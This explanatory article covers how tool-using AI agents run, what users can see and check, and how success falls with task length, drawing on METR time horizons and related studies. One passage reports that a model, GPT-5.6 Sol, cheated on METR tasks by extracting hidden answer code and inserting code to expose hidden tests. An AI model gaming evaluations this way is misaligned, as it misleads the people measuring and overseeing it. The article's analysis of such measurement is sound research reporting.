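# Tool-using AI agents and their users: finishing long tasks, sharing an understanding, and checking what was done

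## What a tool-using agent does and what its user can see

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out using outside software, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Each request to outside software, such as a search engine, file system, calendar or payment service, is a tool call. People give agents jobs in ordinary language (fix this bug, compile a market survey, book my travel) and then mostly let them work on their own. A job can take hundreds of tool calls, but the user may see only a plan, perhaps a question or two, and a message at the end.

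This creates three difficulties. The agent has to get through a long task without making a mistake that ruins it. The agent and user have to agree on what the user wants, and keep agreeing as the work proceeds. When the work is over, someone has to be able to find out what the agent did and why. Much of the best evidence comes from coding agents, because software engineers took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that nearly half of the tool calls in its sample were for software engineering and that no other field made up more than a few per cent.

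Software agents are much older than language models. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier systems with today's agents. Older planning systems took their goals in a formal language. Voice assistants accepted requests such as "set an alarm clock for 8 am tomorrow", but they matched each request to one of a fixed set of skills and did not adapt to what an earlier skill had returned. Today's agents take free-form requests, and their tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, are general enough for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Agents can also use these tools to change things outside the conversation, for example by spending money, deleting files or sending emails. But free-form language is ambiguous, and the paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books a luxury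 resort far from the meeting.

### The loop, step by step

Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. Agents for other work run much the same loop with different tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that the field is converging on a definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

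The user types a request. The program around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, adds the request to a longer text that already holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and some facts about the setting, such as which folder is open. This combined text is called the context, and it is everything the model can read at that moment. The model then writes either a tool call or a message to the user. If it writes a tool call, the scaffold executes the call, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the lengthened text back to the model. Each such pass is called a step, and the steps repeat until the model writes a message with no tool call. The scaffold then shows the message and returns control to the user.

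That message may be a report of finished work or a question. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the final message, so a question and its answer can come partway through a run.

The model only produces text. The scaffold carries out every action, such as deleting a file or spending money, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. Two products built on the same model can differ in what they can do, what they ask permission for and what they show on the screen.

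The context has a maximum length, and each step of the loop uses some of it. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the instructions and the request take up 5,000, and each step adds 2,000. After 97 steps the context holds 199,000 tokens and has no room for a 98th step. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so scaffolds need a way to continue once the context is full. The usual way is compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary.

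Most stretches of work end well before then. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

### An example: a trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user named Dana writes to a travel agent of this kind: "Book me a trip to the conference in Lisbon, 12 to 14 May. I need to be there by the evening of the 11th. Keep flights and hotel under €1,200, and pay for nothing until I confirm." The run might go like this.

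| Step | What the model writes or calls | What comes back | Does Dana see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Files a plan: check the venue, find a flight, find a hotel, ask Dana, book | The scaffold stores the plan and displays it | Yes |
| 2 | Opens the conference website | Venue address; the last session ends at 16:00 on the 14th | No |
| 3 | Searches for flights | 14 options; the model picks a non-refundable return at €385, landing at 15:10 on the 11th | No |
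| 4 | Searches for hotels near the venue | 9 options; the model picks one at €210 a night, €630 for three nights, with free cancellation until 9 May | No |
| 5 | Asks Dana whether to book this flight and hotel for €1,015 in all | Dana answers yes | Yes |
| 6 | Pays for the flight | A ticket number | No |
| 7 | Pays for the hotel | A booking number | No |
| 8 | Writes the final message: trip booked, €1,015 spent, both numbers attached | Nothing; the run ends | Yes |

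Dana sees three of the eight steps, and the five she doesn't see include both payments. Her decision at step 5 depends on the model's choice from steps 3 and 4. If one of the other flights landed at 22:40 and cost €310, she might have counted that as "the evening" and taken it, but she wouldn't know it existed.

Of the six tool calls, only the payment for the flight cannot be reversed. Even one in six is a high share compared with current use. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. That figure is reassuring about agent use overall but not much help in judging a single run. Coding work adds many file edits that are easy to reverse, while a travel booking may consist of a few harmless searches and one irreversible purchase.

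Dana's instruction to pay for nothing until she confirms is a side constraint, a standing rule about how the agent may do the job. In the run above, the rule is a sentence in the context, and it works only if the sentence is still there and the model acts on it. A scaffold can enforce the same rule by refusing to run the payment tool until the user presses a button. Products differ a great deal in when they require approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agents, found that ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent Comet goes ahead on its own once it has started. Protections can also cover some tools and miss others. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user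 connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

Seeing only three steps out of eight is probably not unusual. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, ten give detailed traces of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without detailed traces of the tool calls. Twelve offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documentation and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, so a product with thin documentation may look more opaque than it is. The index also leaves out agents that can only code.

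What users see also depends on settings and versions. In spring 2026 Anthropic turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive Claude Code sessions, though a setting restores them. In July it changed the overview of a user's sessions, replacing the raw text of tool calls in each row with a coloured status word and a headline written by a classifier. Claude Code developer bcherny gave a decent reason for hiding things, writing on the forum Hacker News that users "don't want to drown in a sea of log output" when they are looking for the few actions that matter to them. Bansal and colleagues make the same point with an imagined social media agent that announces every draft and schedule change. Its user stops reading closely and so misses the notice that one post will now go out during a sensitive industry event.

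### Plan, log and work report

A run of this kind produces a plan, a log and a work report. The model writes the plan before doing most of the work, using the request and whatever else is in its context. Codex, for example, gives its model a special tool for writing and revising plans. The scaffold writes the log, which records each tool call as the model issued it and each result as the tool returned it. The model writes the work report at the end, using whatever is in its context by then.

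Two of the three therefore come from the agent whose work is being checked. Suppose Dana had also asked for bookings she could cancel. In the plan at step 1, the agent promises refundable bookings, and in the report at step 8, it tells her she can cancel both free of charge. The plan and the report agree, but a search result in the log marks the €385 fare as non-refundable. Dana could not find this error by comparing the plan with the report.

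The log shows that the model picked the €385 flight from 14 options, but not why. Some scaffolds also keep the model's reasoning (what Anthropic calls a transcript includes it, along with the model's messages), but the user may not be able to read it. Codex, for example, receives the reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A log may not match the state of the world either. In an example from Anthropic's guide to testing agents, an agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. WebArena, a test for browser agents, likewise checks the shop's records for the order, because a confirmation page can appear when no order exists.

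### Judging the agent from the user's side

A human-centred assessment of an agent measures whether a person gets what they wanted, can steer the work while it is under way, and can check it. Bansal and colleagues similarly write that users need to express their goals and limits clearly, monitor the agent, correct it and verify what it did. Dana's trip shows that getting the desired result, steering the work and checking it don't always go together, so a test can't measure only the easiest one and assume the others.

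Suppose the agent asks at step 5 and Dana agrees, but the last seat on the flight sells before step 6 and every other fare is over budget. The agent stops and reports that it has booked nothing, and the log confirms this. Dana had full control and knows the outcome, but she still has no trip.

The agent might instead skip step 5, pay for the flight and hotel that Dana would have chosen, and then tell her what it booked, with the amounts and booking numbers. She gets what she wanted and can confirm every part of it, but she had no say over €1,015 of her own money. From her point of view, the agent guessed right by luck, and she could not have got the fare refunded if it had guessed wrong.

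A user may be unable to check the work even when the agent has understood her and finished the task. Suppose the agent asks Dana to confirm, she does, both bookings go through, and the final message reads "All done, enjoy Lisbon!" The product keeps no log that she can open, and the message doesn't include the booking numbers. The agent could have sent the same message if the hotel payment had silently failed, and Dana would find out only at the reception desk.

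A test that looked only for two valid reservations within the budget would fail the run with the sold-out flight and pass the other two. Anthropic's guide therefore describes graders that read the record of the run as well as the final state. For example, a grader might require that a customer service agent verify a caller's identity before it pays a refund. Even the final state can be hard to score from the user's point of view. In a simulated flight-booking task mentioned in the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed under the test's rules, although Anthropic judged that the passenger ended up with a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind.

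## How the chance of success falls as a task gets longer

Dana's trip took eight steps. An agent that makes several hundred tool calls has many more chances to go wrong, and can fail the whole task even if it handles almost every step well. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single ones.

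### Compounding errors and repairs

Let p be the probability that an agent gets one step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step has no effect on the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times:

success over t steps = p^t

To find the length of task that the agent completes at some chosen rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

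t = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task and about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Its chance of completing a 500-step task is less than 1%. People often use this arithmetic to argue that agents built on language models can't do long tasks, because their errors compound.

Under the formula, small improvements in accuracy also let an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the errors can do tasks ten times as long. A rise from 99% to 99.9% has this effect, but a test of single steps would show it as a gain of less than one percentage point.

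The assumption that every error is fatal is the weakest part of the model. A coding agent that misspells a function's name usually gets an error message at the next step and corrects it. Suppose the agent makes an error at 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its errors. Then only 0.1% of steps produce an error that ruins the task, so the agent does as well as one that is 99.9% accurate and can't repair anything. In a task of 693 steps, it makes about seven errors on average, and in half of its runs it repairs them all.

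| Share of errors repaired | Steps with an unrepaired error | Length completed at 50% | Length completed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The repairs also take steps, but not many. If each repair takes ten, the agent in the third row spends about 60 extra steps on a 693-step task.

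The compounding argument therefore fails if its formula uses the rate of all errors, because only unrepaired errors count. But success still falls exponentially with task length as long as a fixed share of errors goes unrepaired. The agent in the third row, for example, would complete a task of 6,931 steps only once in a thousand attempts. Recovery raises the length at which tasks become hopeless, possibly far beyond that of any task people want done.

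How much the chance of success changes with task length depends on the work. Compilers and automatic tests expose many coding errors within seconds, but an agent that books the wrong hotel may get a normal confirmation. Some errors, such as paying for the wrong non-refundable flight, can't be repaired even when the agent notices them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. METR instead measures task length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate.

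METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group publishes its readings, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

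S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which S(t) is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%.

A two-hour horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals come to each task with little or no background, as a new hire would, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. The work within a task must also be connected. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, can be one long task.

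The numbers apply mainly to software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons puts horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but puts horizons for tasks that require viewing and operating a screen 40 to 100 times lower. The software figure is therefore a poor starting point for judging whether an agent can spend an afternoon using booking sites.

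### Readings at the edge of the test

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that model's horizon as roughly 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could then measure.

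METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Estimating the length at which an agent fails half the time requires plenty of tasks on which it fails, and very long tasks are scarce. METR's larger test suite, announced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. The older suite had 170, with only 14 that long. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, a handful of failures determines where the fitted curve falls, and the true horizon could be much higher or somewhat lower. The problem appeared well before Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper limit above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

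The human times are noisy too. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR estimates that correcting for this noise might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard agent scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it inserted code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) writes in its summary of the evaluation that the measured horizon "depends heavily" on how the evaluators detect and treat such attempts. They can count a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it, and the choice changes the success rate on that task. Because there are few long tasks, each one strongly affects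 the curve, so a single horizon figure for this model would mostly reflect how the evaluators chose to score cheating.

METR has since published an update to its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

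Figures from inside companies are also well below the benchmark readings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates had been 23% and 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with the four hours he reads off METR's chart for Mythos Preview. The 16 minutes includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Part of the gap comes from measuring tasks by how long a person takes, because a specialist may finish a task much faster than METR's newcomers do. But the gap is still a good reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon will hold for one's own work.

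### A half-life for agents

A user who needs a job done reliably cares more about 80% or 99% than about 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for getting from one to the other. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, took METR's data and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard. A constant hazard gives

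S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

which is the p^t model again, with human minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Under this model the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord took the rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes. (A constant hazard is compatible with some recovery, as the table of repairs shows. It rules out recovery that gets better or worse over the course of a task.)

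Ord's best example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. He considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. Later models were further from the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for both horizons for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder gives them for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
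|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | any | any | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Predictions based on a half-life can be far off, as the Opus figures show. If Opus completes 80% of 27-minute tasks and its hazard is constant, it should complete about 9% of 289-minute tasks. METR estimated that it completes 50% of them.

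Some of this gap is probably measurement error. METR's March note suggests that noise in the human times raises 50% horizons and lowers 80% horizons for the best models. Its central corrections would raise the Opus ratio from 0.09 to about 0.16, still only half of what Ord's model predicts. Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and the slopes for the ten leading models on the larger suite imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.25. The size of the gap depends on the tasks and the fitting method, but it appears in all of these models.

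The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 104 seconds, while METR's curve, with the slope Zhao fitted for GPT-5 on the larger suite, gives about 22 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

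A success rate that drops early and then flattens out looks like a falling hazard. Agents would fail most often near the start of a task, and those that got past the start would be less likely to fail in each further minute. Zhao cites an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted curves that allow the hazard to rise or fall and found that it falls for the best models and falls more steeply for humans. Ord gave up the constant half-life in a February 2026 post, which Zhao quotes, and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

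METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, and the tasks may differ in difficulty as well as length. It doesn't follow agents through a single task, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. If that were true, a user could watch the first half-hour of a run closely and then relax.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task. At a length of one hour, the agent completes 93% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. The overall rate is 47% at two hours, 38% at four hours and 29% at eight hours. Taken alone, the overall rates suggest a 41% chance of failing in the first hour and about a 10% chance per hour later on. The apparent hazard falls because the agent completes almost none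 of the hard tasks at longer lengths, so the overall rate declines only as slowly as the rate for easy tasks. This made-up mixture has a 50% horizon of 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, almost the same as METR measured for o3.

Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord described it in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that some mixture of constant hazards exactly produces any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1. β is in that range exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of nine of the ten leading models on the larger suite. A different mixture, in which the hazard rises within every task, produces the same curve. So METR's curve can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, however many tasks METR adds.

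### What repeated runs can tell

Running the agent more than once on each task gives information that the curve lacks. Imagine two agents that both score 50% on a set of tasks. One solves half the tasks every time and never solves the others. The other solves every task half the time. With one run per task nobody can tell them apart. With two runs per task, the first agent succeeds twice on 50% of the tasks and the second on only 25%. (This two-run rate is pass^2, the simplest case of a reliability measure called pass^k.)

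Real agents fall in between. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, it would succeed twice in a row on about 42% of all the tasks. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, whom Zhao also cites, found that all runs of a given agent on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. At a 50% horizon, much of the variation in outcomes therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck between runs of the same task.

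Zhao uses the two-run rate to test whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. If it stays constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as hard as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind, because either way the agent must get through 60 minutes at the same risk. If the hazard rises, the 60-minute run is harder than the two shorter runs because its second half is riskier than its first, and if the hazard falls, the 60-minute run is easier.

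Zhao models the hazard for each task as the task's difficulty multiplied by a function whose shape depends on a number k. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. Under this model, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. For GPT-5 on the older suite, comparing only runs that METR started in different batches, Zhao estimates 1/k at 0.30. Two successes at a given length are therefore about as likely as one success at 1.23 times that length, compared with twice that length under a constant hazard.

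The method may have to detect small differences. For a curve with β = 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if k were 0.8, 36% if it were 1 and 43% if it were 2. Zhao therefore reports intervals. No model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range for a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. On the older suite, the intervals for all five leading models, again from runs in different batches, lay entirely within the range for a rising hazard. Results on the larger suite were less consistent. The results for nine of ten leading models indicated a rising hazard when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

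These results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. A server fault that ruined several runs at once would make their outcomes agree and look like evidence for a rising hazard, so Zhao compares runs from different batches. The spread of difficulty must also be the same among long tasks as among short ones, METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on the results, and the success curve must have the form that METR fits. Zhao also doesn't correct for the large number of intervals. Noise in the human times, however, may hide some of a rising hazard.

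Zhao's reading also depends on the assumption that a two-hour task is a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the data fit another explanation equally well. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute, in which case the agent's mistakes need not become more frequent as it works.

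I put more weight on Zhao's proof than on these estimates. The proof removes the main support for the claim that agents get safer as a run goes on, and the estimates are weak evidence for the opposite. To find out what happens within a run, researchers have to hold the kind of task fixed, vary its length and score each step, for example by having a model keep a running sum.

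## Whether mistakes become more likely as a run goes on

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the running-sum experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model starts with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn (one message and one answer), it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to its running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and then 57.

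In this task, the model only has to carry out a plan, and every step is as easy as the one before. The dictionary in its context supplies the knowledge it needs, and the words it receives are the plan, so its failures can't come from missing knowledge or bad planning.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't lower later scores, and a drop in accuracy means the model is making new mistakes.

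They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, contrary to the p^t model, although a steady accuracy of about 95% would also have brought the chance below 50% by then.

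Most of the difficulty came from keeping a running total up to date while also looking up numbers. Models did the lookups and the additions almost perfectly over many turns when they had no total to maintain. When they were given the numbers and only had to add them to a running total, their accuracy fell slowly.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history always had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

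Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so part of the decline is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of planted errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

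Larger models largely avoided the decline caused by a run's length alone. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier turns were correct, but they still got worse as more errors were planted in those turns.

Reasoning before answering made the bigger difference. With their "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained to favor right answers over likely text, and because their old reasoning was removed from the context. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier totals, which they didn't need because every word they had received was still in the context. An agent that has to build on an earlier result can't always ignore it. Asking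 an ordinary model to think step by step wasn't enough, since Gemma 3 models prompted this way still did worse after a history with errors.

Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add the numbers assigned to 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432, while the best models without reasoning could handle no more than six. These results are a year old, and the models' makers have since replaced them with newer ones.

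### Later tests

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reasoning gives less protection when the model has to read the earlier mistake. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut accuracy from 65% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and from 52% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on those problems, but fell from 88% to 82% on problems from the following year.

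Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, their new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were. The wrong solutions came from a few strong open models, so the model being tested often hadn't written the one it was given. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems that those strong models sometimes got wrong. The experiment therefore shows how a bad draft can affect a model's answers on problems near the limit of its ability, but not how often agents end up working from a bad draft.

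Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, went back to simple steps and scored the parts of each one separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records in a row, and for each one it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong, and its error rate on the sums didn't clearly rise. But the risk of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Most of the added errors were false alarms, in which the model said a new code had appeared before. These rose from one in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

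Serval then replaced one counter value in the model's history with a value that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning because the model makes no new mistakes as it counts, though the result may be just as bad for the user.

It is harder to say how much self-conditioning happens in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read through failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. The resemblance doesn't establish the cause, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be following its own bad example or may have no better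 idea.

### Two studies of longer agent tasks

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues for something close to the p^t model. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four artificial tasks. Three involve applying a list of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, and editing a string. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to find the next one. Mittal compared three curve shapes for each combination of model and task, and the curve that assumes a constant chance of success per step fitted best in 28 of 36 cases.

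A constant error rate fits the tool-calling results poorly. If the rate were constant, the success rate over 16 links would be the square of the success rate over eight. The table shows the four models that completed at least 90% of the four-link chains.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
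| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Three of the four did worse than predicted, two of them much worse. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a result of 13% where 76% was predicted. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step, averaged over long runs, fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. If the scoring compares each step with the true state, part of that fall could come from earlier errors carried forward, as with Serval's counter. Either way, the good fit of Mittal's and METR's curves doesn't show what happens within a run.

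Mittal's forecasts for real work are too inconsistent to use. They start from an average reliability of 61% per step and give a 42% chance of completing eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

Mittal also claims that success declines because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. When models performed the same operations with a shortened history, each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about 50%, compared with 36% with the full history. But the shortened history kept only a carried state and the most recent turns, so the models also had less information. The result is only weak evidence that a long context is harmless, though it is good evidence against shortening the history in this way.

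The contents of the context seem to matter more than either study's account of length suggests. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter that had never failed went wrong in all 20 runs, although the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. A shorter block that listed the codes seen so far appeared to disrupt the counter more.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the basic scaffold, average success was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

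Khanal and colleagues call this decline "super-linear", meaning faster than a constant error rate would produce. They base this on two models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a task in the 30-minute to two-hour group counts as four short ones, the expected completion rate is 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model achieved 22%. When the same calculation is applied to all ten models, however, eight did better than predicted. The eight include Mistral Nemo, for which Khanal and colleagues had used the five-to-30-minute group instead. Their figures therefore don't support a general super-linear decline.

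They also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that errors make further errors more likely. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the start, since an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

The kind of work made a large difference. Scores that give credit for partly finished tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a coding task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of dependent steps in a long job is therefore probably a better guide to its risk than how long it would take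 a person.

The three studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Sinha and colleagues show that the risk of a new mistake rises when a model without reasoning has to keep a value up to date. Mittal's step-by-step figures show a decline that isn't visible in the overall curves. Khanal and colleagues, like METR, compare different tasks at each length, so their results can't distinguish a rising risk of mistakes from greater task difficulty. None of the three shows whether a current reasoning agent makes more mistakes late in an ordinary job, though the effect of wrong drafts gives some reason to expect it.

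Newer models still score lower on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, their scores on one group of tasks fell at 13 stages to about a fifth of their short-task scores. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex, so the scaffold also affects how much scores fall.

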